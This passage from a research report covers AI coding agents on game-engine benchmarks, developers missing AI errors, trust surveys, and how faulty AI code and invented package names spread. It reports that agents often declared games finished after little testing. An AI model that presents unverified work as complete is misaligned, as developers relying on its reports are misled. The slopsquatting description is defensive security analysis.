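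For a fifth benchmark, described in *From Code to Playable Systems*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents design documents for 50 complete games, ten each for Unity, Unreal, Godot, Defold and Roblox Studio. Their software tests each game by playing it with real input.

| Study | Engine | Best model | Best score | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| La and colleagues | Unreal | Claude Fable 5 | 46.4% | Tasks that passed every test |
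| Chi and colleagues | Godot | Gemini 3 Pro | 53.8% | Tasks that passed their tests |
| Luo and colleagues | Godot | Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.5% | Points from a model grader |
| Zhou and colleagues | Unity | GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.5% | Tests passed, averaged over tasks |
| Dong and colleagues | Five engines | GPT-6 Astra | 71.4 of 100 | Points, mostly from playing the game |

The benchmarks' scores aren't comparable. An agent that passes 14 of 20 tests on a task gets 70% in the Unity benchmark but would get 0% in the Unreal one. *GameCraft-Bench* gives 70% of its weight to the amount of content and the artwork, and only 15% to whether the game's rules work. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 55% on the rules. On a small sample of one model's games, human graders gave an average score of 22.7%, while GPT-5.5 gave 26.0%.

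Claude Fable 5 came first in the Unreal benchmark, but its lead over the next three entries wasn't statistically significant. Its runs cost $42.20 per solved task, compared with $7.01 for one version of GPT-5.5. Chi and colleagues' results are also uncertain because they built their tasks from public tutorials, and Zhou and colleagues point out that models may have seen the solutions in training.

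None of the five benchmarks includes Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. Current models may be able to do more when they have more time. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic engineer's report that Claude Fable 5.2 wrote the first version of a shooting game from one prompt, in about eight hours and without human feedback. However, that was a browser game, and Anthropic makes the model.

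### Why code that compiles still fails

Engine code written by strong agents now almost always compiles. In the Unreal benchmark, 24 of 1,210 submissions (2%) failed to compile, as did 2.27% of runs in the Unity benchmark. But 821 of the Unreal submissions compiled and ran, yet failed at least one test. The compiler checks that names exist and types fit together, but it can't check whether the game does what it should.

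In an online game, Unreal runs one copy of the game on a server, which holds the official state, and another for each connected player. To show a character's health correctly, the code must mark the value to be copied to the players, change it only on the server, and redraw the health bar in each player's copy when the new value arrives. Code that misses one of these steps can still compile, and a developer who tests alone may see the health go down as expected while another player's screen stays the same. La and colleagues found 348 submissions that passed every test involving a single copy of the game, but 64 of those failed when the tests also checked a connected player's copy.

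Code can also run at the wrong moment. For example, it might request data from part of the engine before that part has started, or send a message to an object the game has already destroyed. Of the 821 submissions that ran and failed, 316 failed a test of this kind, 280 failed a test of networked play, and 227 failed because separate files didn't fit together. Logic errors inside a single function were more common than any of these, at 618. The counts overlap because many submissions failed in several ways, and they are approximate because the researchers used a model to help sort the tests.

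One task was to write the match cycle of a cooperative game in which players survive rounds of enemies and visit a trader between rounds. Five of the eleven agents passed nine of its ten tests. No agent passed the tenth, which ran two rounds over a network. La and colleagues had told the agents not to run the game or the editor, so compiler messages were their only warning of mistakes, whereas a human developer could have played the match.

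In Unity, many failures came from the scene rather than the code. Of the tests failed by Claude Opus 5, one of the strongest models in the benchmark, 28% involved a wrong position, size or other number, 25% missing or unfinished work, 19% wrong behaviour while the game ran, 18% scene structure or connections between objects, and 11% appearance. Weaker agents left far more work undone. Every agent found it hard to build scenes. The average score for scene building was 44.3%, compared with 71.1% for particle effects and shaders (small programs that control how surfaces look), where a task often needs a change to only one script or setting.

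Godot projects have the same weakness. A Godot scene is a tree of "nodes", each with one job, such as drawing a character or detecting contact. Chi and colleagues found that agents often attached nodes in the wrong place in the tree, left out the signals that one part of the game uses to respond to events in another, or chose the wrong pictures for an animation. All the names in such a project can be correct, so checking for invented functions won't reveal the fault.

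### Playing the game

Dong and colleagues have the best evidence on whole games. Agents earned an average of 8.9 to 9.7 points out of 10, depending on the engine, for producing projects that imported, compiled and opened. But only 16% of runs produced a game that the test software could play to the end, and only 4% produced one that also kept saved progress after a restart and passed every critical check. GPT-6 Astra scored 65 of the 90 points that don't depend on a model grader, and the other six entries scored 41 or less. Engineers who worked with coding agents for 6 to 14 hours per game averaged 87.3, so it was possible to follow the design documents.

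About nine runs in ten ended before the one-hour limit, so time wasn't the main obstacle. Most agents decided the game was finished and stopped. They spent at most 13.3% of their steps playing or looking at it.

To see whether more testing would help, the researchers instructed an agent to list the requirements, check them by playing the game, fix what failed and replay the affected parts. On 15 of the hardest games, this raised the scores of three models by 14 to 24 points out of 90. The instructions contained no facts about any engine, so part of what looks like ignorance of an engine is a failure to test.

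The engine also affects how much an agent learns about its errors before it runs the game. Dong and colleagues had agents build the same games on two engines. The Unreal versions beat the Godot versions by 21.5 points on average, and the Unity versions beat them by 10.4, even though Unreal is much harder to operate and Godot's text files are easy for a model to read. The researchers explain the gap by how much each engine checks in advance. Unity and Unreal compile the code and check the connections in a scene, while many errors in a Godot script appear only when the line runs. This explanation fits the results for Kimi K3, whose agent never ran its games. It scored 5.8 points out of 90 on Defold, which also leaves most errors until the game runs, and 55.7 on Unity. Each comparison covered only ten games, and the starting project and the manual changed along with the engine, so the size of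 the gap is uncertain.

If this is right, a developer who copies code from a chat model into Godot will get fewer early warnings than one who copies code into Unity.

It's less clear how much agents gain from seeing the game. Chi and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 screenshots of the Godot editor and instructions for recording video of the running game, and its success rate rose from 41.1% to 52.0%. Most of the other models improved by less. In Unity, however, Zhou and colleagues found that three agents scored between 1 and 2 points higher without images. The tasks probably explain some of the difference. Many of the Godot tasks required an agent to pick the right frames from a sheet of drawings, which it can't do from text. Unity stores much of a scene as text, and reading an object's exact position there is more reliable than judging it from a picture. In one of the three Unity comparisons, other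 tools may have been turned off along with the images.

### Tools from the engine makers

Engine makers now offer their own AI tools. According to Zhou and colleagues, Unity has a test version of an assistant inside its editor and an official way for outside agents to control the editor, and Unreal Engine 5.8 has an experimental plugin from Epic for the same purpose. An engine maker has the current documentation and knows which version the developer is running, so its tool ought to have an advantage over a general chat model.

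The only measurements in these benchmarks come from Codely, an agent built for Unity. It appears to be Unity's own, since Zhou and colleagues also call it "Unity Codely". More than half of its actions use dedicated tools for working with the engine. When the researchers removed those tools, three models' scores fell by 2.0, 5.8 and 7.4 points. Codely also beat OpenCode, a general coding agent, with every model run in both, by up to 23 points.

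Most models did better still in their makers' general coding agents. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 62.3% in Codely and 72.5% in OpenAI's Codex, and Claude Opus 5 scored 68.8% in Codely and 71.8% in Claude Code. Only Qwen 3.8 Max did better in Codely than in its maker's agent. Knowledge of the engine helped, but less than a good match between the model and the agent.

None of the five benchmarks tested Epic's documentation assistant for Unreal. Such an assistant answers questions but doesn't edit the project, so even a good score for an agent like Codely would be a poor guide to the assistant's accuracy. A fair test would require asking real questions about a stated version of Unreal and running the suggested code in the engine.

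## Do developers notice the wrong answers?

A wrong answer from a chat model does little harm if the developer recognises it before using it. Kabir and colleagues found errors in 52% of ChatGPT's answers in 2023, and the programmers they tested missed 39% of the wrong answers. Their experiment had only 12 participants and used GPT-3.5, which is now outdated, but a larger experiment in 2026 found a similar weakness.

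### Twelve programmers and eight questions

Seven of the 12 participants were graduate students, four were undergraduates and one was a software engineer. They had three to eight years of programming experience, and eight of them rated themselves proficient. The Purdue researchers picked eight questions at random from those they had already labelled. ChatGPT had answered five of these eight wrongly and three correctly.

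For each question, participants rated how well they knew the topic, then read an answer by ChatGPT and one by a person on Stack Overflow, in random order and with identical formatting. They rated both answers, chose the one they preferred and guessed which was ChatGPT's. They could search the web, read documentation and run code, but they couldn't look at Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT the same question. They had 20 minutes and got through about five questions on average, or roughly two minutes per answer.

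The participants weren't always fooled. On a five-point scale, they rated the human answers 4.41 for correctness on average and ChatGPT's answers 3.21, and they identified ChatGPT's answer 81% of the time. They still preferred ChatGPT's answer in 35% of cases, and 77% of those answers were wrong. That share is high partly because five of the eight ChatGPT answers (63%) were wrong, but it suggests that correctness had little to do with participants' preference for ChatGPT's answers.

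When the researchers asked participants why they had missed an error, seven mentioned the logical explanations and the thorough, readable solutions. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, and two said the answers sounded human. Four participants liked ChatGPT's polite, well-structured style, and one said it felt as if the answer was "trying to teach me something".

The 39% is a rough figure. The participants rated 56 ChatGPT answers, of which about 35 would have been wrong, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 55%. It's also hard to say whether developers at work would do better or worse. The participants knew they were supposed to look for errors and had a second answer for comparison, but they had little time, and it didn't matter to them whether the code worked.

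### Wrong code is harder to recognise than right code

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) tested 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professionals, in an online survey. An assertion is a line of code that checks a result and raises an error if the result is wrong. The study used 26 short functions for which GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written both a correct and an incorrect assertion. Each participant saw ten functions, each with its description and an assertion, and decided whether the assertion was right.

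Developers accepted 74% of the correct assertions but recognised only 49% of the incorrect ones as wrong. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 either way.

The function `common` takes two lists and returns the items that appear in both, each listed once. Given `[1, 1, 2]` and `[1, 4]`, it returns `[1]`. The incorrect assertion didn't remove duplicates from the first list, so it expected `[1, 1]` and raised an error. Only 10% of the people who saw this assertion noticed the fault, and 92% accepted the correct one. The faulty assertion passes on both examples in the function's description, so a reader who tried only those would have found nothing wrong.

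People who caught an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, compared with 97 for people who accepted one. Kaufman and Murali suggest this may be because programmers are inclined to accept what a model writes, or because finding a fault is harder than confirming that code is right.

These rates imply that reading alone is a weak filter. Suppose one answer in ten is wrong, and a developer accepts 74% of the right answers and 51% of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is then

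$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.51}{0.10 \times 0.51 + 0.90 \times 0.74} \approx 0.07$$

Reading the answers would have cut the error rate from 10% to 7%, but the developer would also have rejected a quarter of the right answers. Real developers can probably do better, because assertions are dense logic and most answers about a framework are easier to read. But half of the assertions in the experiment were wrong, and a developer who uses a good model and rarely sees a mistake may check less carefully.

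### Explanations can raise confidence without helping

Kaufman and Murali found that even exact comments in plain English didn't significantly improve people's accuracy in judging the assertions, compared with no comments. They had expected the comments to help. Each participant saw ten assertions, some with an exact comment, some with a comment that was too strict, too loose or wrong, and some with no comment.

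Participants did worst with the loose comments, which left out part of what the assertion checked. They judged 54% of the assertions with loose comments correctly, compared with 63% of those with no comment. That difference could be chance, but they did significantly worse with loose comments than with exact ones. Loose comments also made them more confident than having no comment did (4.25 out of 5, compared with 3.99). This fits what the Purdue participants said about ChatGPT's explanations, and chat models usually explain the code they write.

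The probability a model assigns to each token it writes seems to be a poor warning of wrong code, though it is the obvious signal to show developers. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) compares these probabilities in programs that passed their tests and programs that failed. On two sets of short programming problems, the average was typically above 0.90 for both groups, and on one set the groups differed by only about 0.01. On BigCodeBench, whose tasks need libraries, some models assigned higher probabilities to their failed programs than to their correct ones. The models included CodeLlama and OpenCoder, which are far behind the current leaders, so newer models may provide a better signal.

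### How many developers trust AI?

In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, which had over 49,000 responses, 46% of developers distrusted the accuracy of AI output, up from 31% a year earlier (Stack Overflow, 2025). The share who trusted it fell from 43% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping*.

Press reports often put the share of developers who trust AI at 29% instead of 33%, and ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) gives both figures. The lower one comes from a Stack Overflow blog post, *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), which says that trust fell from 40% to 29%. Both of those numbers are three or four points lower than the corresponding numbers in the pair that includes 33%. The gap is about the share of people who "highly" trust AI, which TechRadar's *Developers are finding it hard to trust AI* (2025)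 gives as 2.5% among experienced developers and 6.1% among beginners. So the 29% probably includes only people who "somewhat" trust AI, and 33% is the better figure for everyone who trusts it.

The sources also give different figures for the most common complaint. The same blog post says that 45% of respondents were frustrated by "AI solutions that are almost right, but not quite". ADMIN Magazine's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2025) gives 66% for that complaint and 45% for the time it takes to debug AI code. Stack Overflow's press release also gives 45% for debugging, so 66% is almost certainly the right figure for almost-right solutions.

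Developers who complain that answers are almost right have eventually noticed the errors. They can't report errors they missed, so even an accurate count of complaints is weak evidence of how many errors go unnoticed.

In 2026, Stack Overflow asked a different question. Instead of asking about accuracy, it asked how far people trust the output of AI tools and agents in their work, and most of the possible answers included a condition. Stack Overflow (2026) published these results from 14,304 responses:

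| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Don't trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or don't use AI | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the four answers that express some trust, gets 87%, and calls this a huge increase from 31% the year before. The two figures aren't comparable, because a developer who distrusted AI's accuracy in 2025 but used its output after checking it could choose the first of those answers in 2026 without having changed their mind. On the simpler question of how respondents view AI tools, 60% were favourable in 2025 and 62% in 2026, so it's hard to believe that trust nearly tripled.

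Part of the earlier fall in trust might have a similar cause. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) says that the 2025 survey added a neutral answer, which shifted some responses. But a neutral answer should draw people away from both trust and distrust, so it probably doesn't explain why distrust rose by 15 points.

The respondents aren't a random sample of developers either. They chose to take part, and Stack Overflow advertises the survey mainly on its own website, blog and email list, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). Stack Overflow also sells access to its archive of human answers, so it benefits when people doubt machine-written answers.

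### Distrusting a tool and using it anyway

Solidity is a programming language for contracts that run on blockchains, where a mistake can cost users money. Solidity (2026) reports that 88% of the 1,095 respondents to its 2025 survey use AI tools at least monthly and 45% express distrust in the output. Despite this risk, the level of distrust is almost the same as in Stack Overflow's much broader survey.

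If both percentages refer to all the respondents, at least a third of them (88 + 45 − 100 = 33%) use AI every month and distrust it. This is reasonable if they check the answers, but the surveys provide much less evidence on whether they do. In 2025, about 35% of Stack Overflow's respondents said that some of their visits to the site followed problems with AI. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 16% visited the site more often to check the source of AI answers, and 93% thought it at least somewhat important that AI tools cite their sources, though this doesn't show how many of them open those sources.

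The most direct figures are second-hand. In *The Half-Life of Knowing How*, a personal blog post, paddo (2026) says that 96% of developers don't trust what AI writes and 48% check it. These figures depend heavily on wording, since the 96% could include everyone with less than complete trust, and "checking" could mean anything from glancing at the code to testing it properly. Daws (2026), in *Developers trust AI agents yet still verify code manually*, is more reassuring and reports that manual checks still control which code reaches production.

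The Purdue experiment is small, but it is better evidence on this point because the researchers could compare what people said with what they did. Ten of the 12 participants stressed that ChatGPT's answers need to be verified before use. All 12 copied code from at least one answer into their own editor to try it, and seven looked up unfamiliar terms or read documentation. Together, they still missed 39% of the wrong answers. So even developers who distrust a model and do some checking can miss many of its errors.

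### Which mistakes people see

Running the code reveals most names that don't exist, even if the developer suspected nothing. To catch mistakes that cause no error message, the developer has to compare the code with something else, and Kaufman and Murali's experiment gives some idea of when that works.

Ten more programmers thought aloud while judging assertions. Assertions were generally easier to judge when people could compare them phrase by phrase with the function's description. For example, the incorrect assertion for a function called `any_int` left out the description's requirement that all the numbers be integers, and 75% of the people who saw it in the main experiment recognised that it was wrong. The fault in the assertion for `common` was harder to see because it appeared only with certain lists. In the think-aloud sessions, seven of the 11 wrong verdicts came from people who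 had relied at least partly on a feeling that the assertion looked right or wrong.

Requirements missing from the code are therefore fairly easy to notice when somebody has written them down. *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that developers overtrusted generated code when its constraints were left unstated. When the specification spelled out the constraints and the unusual cases, developers were more cautious about calling the code correct, even though the code was better.

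A framework imposes many requirements that the developer's request doesn't mention. Someone who asks for a download link in Flask won't write that the browser should save the file instead of showing it in a tab, because they don't know that Flask makes this distinction. Someone who asks for a health bar in Unreal probably won't write that the server must copy the value to each player. If the answer omits the step, comparing it with the request won't reveal the mistake. A developer who knows the framework can supply the missing requirement from memory.

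### Is a newcomer the worst judge?

Newcomers to a framework presumably ask the most questions about it and are probably the least able to judge the answers. Both claims are plausible, but there is little evidence for either.

It isn't clear that newcomers ask AI the most questions. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, the most common use of AI in development was generating code in areas the developer already knew (67%). In 2025, 73% of people learning to program used AI tools, compared with 79% of all respondents. These figures don't settle the matter, because a developer with 15 years of Python experience can still be new to a framework such as Godot.

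Among people learning to program, 37% trusted the accuracy of AI in 2025, compared with 33% of all respondents. Beginners may have good reason for their slightly higher trust, because they tend to ask about popular topics on which models do well.

Neither experiment found that expertise affected judgement. Half of the Purdue participants blamed their mistakes on a lack of expertise, but the researchers found no significant link between how well people knew a topic and whether they missed errors. Kaufman and Murali found that neither programming experience, Python skill, practice in writing assertions nor use of language models predicted accuracy.

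The Purdue result is weak because the sample was small. For example, if participants who knew the topic had missed 4 of 17 wrong answers and those who didn't had missed 10 of 18, the second group would have missed errors more than twice as often, but the difference would still have fallen just short of significance in the researchers' test.

Kaufman and Murali had a larger sample, but their tasks needed no outside knowledge. Everything a participant had to know about `common` was on the screen, so ten years of Python experience gave them no extra facts to check the code against. Their result is good evidence that general experience doesn't make people careful readers of a model's code, but it doesn't show whether knowing Flask helps someone notice a missing `as_attachment=True`.

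The claim is probably right for omitted steps and for functions that behave unexpectedly, where the developer needs a fact that is in neither the request nor the answer. It's probably wrong for invented names, which stop the program whether the developer is an expert or a beginner. A direct test would give the same answers about one framework to people who know it well and to experienced programmers who have never used it. Some answers would contain an invented name, others would omit a step, and both groups could run the code.

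## How do unnoticed errors get into finished work?

Suppose a chat model gives a developer a Flask route for downloading a report but leaves out `as_attachment=True`, so the file opens in a browser tab. The mistake reaches users if the developer, the project's tests and anyone who reviews the change all miss it. It can then spread if people copy the code, publish it in a tutorial, or train a model on the tutorial. Researchers have measured how long some AI-written faults stay in projects and how often models invent package names. Other steps, especially the return of errors through training, are largely conjecture.

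### Code that runs and stays

The developer clicks the link, sees the right text and commits the change (saves it to the project's history). Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, followed 302,600 AI-written commits in about 6,300 GitHub projects, each with at least 100 stars (GitHub's bookmarks). They ran automated code checkers on the files before and after each commit, and attributed a problem to the commit if it was new and on a line the commit had changed. Then they checked whether the problem was still in the project's latest version.

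Depending on the coding assistant, between 7.5% and 14.8% of commits introduced at least one problem, and 22.7% of the problems the researchers tracked were still there at the end. Of the 484,366 problems, 89.3% were "code smells", which make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily break anything. The other 52,000 or so were faults in correctness or security.

The survival figure is hard to apply to the download link. Automated checkers look for patterns such as an undefined name or a duplicated key, so they wouldn't flag the `send_file` call, which is valid code. The study also counted a problem as gone if somebody deleted or rewrote the code around it for another reason, so the other 77.3% weren't all noticed and fixed. It identified AI-written commits by the traces that tools such as GitHub Copilot leave in a project's history, and code pasted from a chat window usually leaves none.

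One of the examples shows that even a mistake that raises an error can last for weeks. In librealsense, Intel's software for its depth cameras, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant, `DEVICE_INIT_SLEEP_SEC`, but never defined the constant. Python raises an error when it runs such a line, but the mistake remained for more than three weeks, until a maintainer added the definition. The file is a frame-rate test, and the message on the fix mentions a weekly test run, so the line probably didn't run often. The download link raises no such error and could easily last much longer.

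### Tests written from the same misunderstanding

Suppose the developer then asks the model for a test of the download route. It might write this:

```
response = client.get("/report")
assert response.status_code == 200
assert response.data == b"Sales: 40\n"
```

Flask's test client fetches the page without a browser, and the test passes because the response has a success code and the right text. The test would fail only if it checked the `Content-Disposition` header, which tells a browser whether to show a file or save it. Anyone who didn't know about `as_attachment` would have no reason to check that header. The project now has a wrong route with a passing test, and the next developer may take the test as a sign that the route works as intended.

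The evidence that tests can encode the mistakes they should catch is indirect. Mehta's agents tended to repeat their own mistakes, so a test may well contain the same error as the code if one model wrote both. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, programmers often accepted wrong assertions that models had written. Together, these results make it likely that some tests encode mistakes, but they don't show how often.

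### What reviewers can and can't catch

A reviewer who opens the pull request sees a valid call and a passing test. They would have to know Flask's defaults or try the link in a browser to notice the error, and they may have dozens of other changes to review.

On 17 February 2026 Rémi Verschelde, one of Godot's main maintainers, complained on Bluesky about "AI slop" pull requests, as PC Gamer reported in *Open-source game engine Godot is drowning in 'AI slop' code contributions*. He wrote that maintainers had to second-guess every pull request from a new contributor, several times a day, asking whether a person had written any of the code, whether the sender understood it, and whether the test results were made up.

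When code was wrong, Godot's maintainers couldn't tell whether a model had written it or a beginner had made an honest mistake. The distinction matters because they spend a lot of time helping beginners improve their changes. Asking didn't settle it, because suspected contributors would reply that they had used AI only for the description, as their English was poor. Verschelde thought the only workable remedy was money to pay more maintainers. He found it ironic to use AI to detect AI, and moving away from GitHub might have driven off genuine contributors.

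At the end of June the foundation behind Godot announced a stricter policy:

- Maintainers already ban anyone who submits work by autonomous agents or by "vibe coding" (accepting a model's code with little reading), and will go on doing so.
- People must write the code themselves. They may use AI for menial jobs such as completing a line or finding and replacing text, and must disclose it.
- Contributors must write their own messages to maintainers, though they may have them translated by machine.
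- Anyone with three or fewer merged pull requests needs permission before adding a feature or restructuring code.
- A human must approve every change before it goes in, as was already the practice.

The foundation mainly argues that writing a pull request has become much easier, while reviewing one takes as much work as before and the number of qualified reviewers hasn't grown. It requires human-written code because a person can take responsibility for the code and repair it later, which a model can't, and because review is partly teaching. Maintainers review in their free time, hoping that a newcomer will become a maintainer, and a model doesn't learn from their comments.

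Neither reason depends on AI code being worse than human code. Better models could ease the worry about repairs, since a model might fix its own code, but they wouldn't supply new maintainers. Better code alone therefore probably won't change Godot's policy, though the foundation says it will re-evaluate it as the tools change.

GameMaker, another game engine, adopted Godot's guidelines on 1 December 2026, according to Indie Tooling's *GameMaker adopts Godot's rules for AI contributions* (2026). The guidelines cover contributions to the engine and leave developers free to use AI in their own games. Most wrong answers about an engine presumably end up in somebody's game, and a developer working alone has no reviewer. Godot's complaints are evidence about workload, but they don't show how many faulty changes reviewers miss.

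### Would a maintainer merge it?

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark to measure whether AI-written changes deserve to pass review. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, for which more than 20 open-source maintainers built tasks from their own projects, taking over 40 hours on each task, and defined what makes a change to those projects "mergeable". Their criteria cover correctness, style, scope and the quality of the tests. Some criteria are "blockers", meaning a maintainer would refuse a change that failed them. A solution that fails a blocker scores zero, and any other solution gets a weighted sum of the criteria it meets.

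Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) made the benchmark harder in October, with larger tasks and 43% more blockers. Its tasks deliberately leave some requirements unstated, such as following the project's conventions and writing tests that would catch a bug. Claude Opus 5.5 came first at launch with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Grok 4.7 with 28.6%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, with 49.1%, in the comparison published with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

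It's tempting to read 49.1% as the share of changes that a maintainer would merge, but that share must be at least as high. No solution can score above 100% and a blocked one scores zero, so if every task counts equally,

$$\text{average score} \le \text{share of solutions that clear the blockers}$$

Fable 5.2 therefore cleared the blockers at least 49% of the time, and probably more often, since few solutions will score perfectly on everything else. The maintainers deliberately made these tasks demanding, so the score is only weak evidence about routine changes. But it does suggest that the best models in late 2026 still produced many changes that a careful maintainer would reject.

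The new benchmark gives particular weight to thoroughness. In one kind of task, the prompt points out a bug in one part of the code, and a thorough agent also fixes the same bug in a similar part. The download link could have this problem if the developer had copied its route to make a second one for invoices. If a user complained that reports open in a tab, a quick repair might add `as_attachment=True` only to the report route, and invoices would still open in a tab.

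### From one commit to 237 projects

The best-documented case of copying involves `react-codeshift`, a package that didn't exist. A package is ready-made code that developers install by name from a public registry, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. The name `react-codeshift` combines those of two real tools, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`, and sounds like a tool for updating code that uses React, a popular library for building web pages.

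The security company Aikido traced the package name to one commit that added 47 AI-written "skills", instruction files that coding agents can open. DZone's *Slopsquatting supply chain attack* reports that people cloned and modified these files, spreading the name to 237 GitHub repositories. In January 2026 Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido, registered the name himself so that nobody else could. The registry then recorded agents' attempts to install it.

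Aikido sells protection against this kind of problem, and one case can't show how common it is. But the case does document how the error reached hundreds of projects. A model made the mistake once, and people spread it, apparently without anyone checking whether the package was real.

### Packages that models invent

An invented package is normally one of the easiest mistakes to notice, because the install command fails. But if someone has published a package under the invented name, the command succeeds, and installing a Python or JavaScript package can immediately run code on the developer's machine. An attacker could therefore publish harmful code under a name that models often invent. Security researchers call this "slopsquatting".

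How much this matters depends on how often models invent packages and whether they repeat the same names. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, collected 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples from 16 models, three commercial and 13 open. Half the prompts were popular Stack Overflow questions. The other half were programming tasks that a model wrote from the descriptions of widely used packages. The researchers took package names from any install commands in the answers, and asked each model which packages its code needed and which packages the task called for. They then checked the names against lists of every package on PyPI and npm.

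Of 2.23 million packages that the models named, 19.7% didn't exist. The average was 5.2% for the commercial models (all versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) and 21.7% for the open ones. The researchers then reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented package, ten times each. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%. An attacker would look for names that keep coming back.

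Those models are now old. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and checked the names against the live registries that November.

| Model | Python packages that don't exist | JavaScript packages that don't exist | Both languages | Answers with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38% | 2.04% | 3.63% | 2.34% |
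| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13% | 1.67% | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64% | 2.74% | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51% | 2.93% | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95% | 2.67% | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini is lowest in the last column partly because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts. DeepSeek, the only open model, did about as well as the commercial ones, so the 2024 gap between open and commercial models has closed among the leading ones.

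The rates for commercial models look almost unchanged since 2024, but the two studies identified package names differently. Churilov took them from install commands and import statements. Spracklen and colleagues avoided import statements because they name modules, and a module's name can differ from its package's. For example, `import yaml` uses a package called PyYAML. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper counted many correct imports as invented packages, and fixing this and some smaller faults cut every model's rate by about a fifth. The rarer mismatches still inflate the rates a little. None of the five models is among the strongest of December 2026, and none could look anything up.

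Small models that people run on their own computers do much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models, some with fewer than 2 billion parameters, invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named. Retrieval cut this to 11.5%. One model with 1.5 billion parameters invented nearly half of the packages it named.

### Has anyone exploited invented names?

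People do install packages that language models invent. Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, describes a test by the researcher Bar Lanyado, who noticed that models kept recommending a package called `huggingface-cli`. Lanyado published a harmless package under that name in January 2024, and it had 30,000 downloads in three months. Download counts can include automated copying and scanning, so fewer than 30,000 developers may have installed it. Spracklen and colleagues add that other projects came to depend on an invented package that Lanyado had published.

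Attackers seem to have made limited use of this opportunity. Churilov found that by November somebody had registered 25 of the 2,282 names that the models had invented in April, about 1%. One of the 25 packages contained malware, which npm removed. Two were empty, and Churilov didn't inspect the other 22. Some may belong to researchers who reserved a name to protect others, as Eriksen did.

He also accidentally published a list of the names that all five models had invented, which gave him a further test. The list stayed online for about six months. In that time, one of the 104 names on the corrected list was registered, compared with 24 of the 2,178 others, or about 1% in each case. With groups this small, though, the test could have reliably detected only a rise to roughly 10%.

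For a rough estimate of the risk, suppose 3% of answers contain one invented package and every invented name is equally common. If one of the 2,282 names belonged to a harmful package, it would appear in about one answer in 76,000. If all 22 uninspected packages were harmful too, about one answer in 3,300 would contain a harmful package. The real risk could be higher, because an attacker would choose the most common names, and the 104 shared names would reach users of all five models. The models also suggested at least 23 other packages that had contained malware before the registries removed them.

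A package's existence is poor evidence that it is the right one. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, built a detector for invented packages and ran it on code from locally run models. Half of the names it flagged were already on PyPI as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects, such as `pil` and `faiss`. A developer who installs one of these gets no error from the install command and may well conclude that the model's answer was right.

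### Forums, tutorials and documentation

A developer who is pleased with the download route might post it as an answer on Stack Overflow. People began posting ChatGPT's answers there as soon as it came out, and the site quickly banned them because they were often wrong. *SOGPTSpotter* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about undoing the latest commit in Git, the standard tool for recording changes to code. ChatGPT recommended `git delete commit`, a command that doesn't exist. The paper also describes an imbalance like the one at Godot. Answers took no effort to produce, many of the people posting them couldn't check them, and the volunteers who could were overloaded.

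Ma and colleagues trained a detector for AI-written answers, and moderators took down 47 posts it flagged. The removals are good evidence that such answers stayed on the site despite the ban, but they don't show that the 47 were wrong, since moderators remove AI-written answers whether or not they are correct.

Sometimes a model's mistake changes a website without anyone copying it. ChatGPT kept sending visitors to a lesson that didn't exist on the site of GDQuest, which publishes lessons on Godot. In June 2025 GDQuest gave them a page, *Platformer Hallucination by ChatGPT* (2025). There GDQuest asks "Did ChatGPT send you here?", explains that the lesson has never existed and points to its real free lessons. As with Eriksen's package, somebody filled the gap with a warning or a harmless placeholder instead of a trap. But the address now leads to a real page, so a program that only checks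 whether links work would accept it. The page's details also describe it as a study guide for Godot 3.

Some systems are also designed to write documentation with language models. *Automating API Documentation from Crowdsourced Knowledge* (Kou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes one that finds Stack Overflow answers about an API, has GPT-4o extract facts from them, and combines the facts into a reference page. It was tested on 48 APIs from Java, Android, Kotlin and TensorFlow. Its pages were up to 77.7% more accurate than those of five other methods, and on average 34.4% of their facts weren't in the official documentation. Most of the 12 people who compared the pages preferred the system's.

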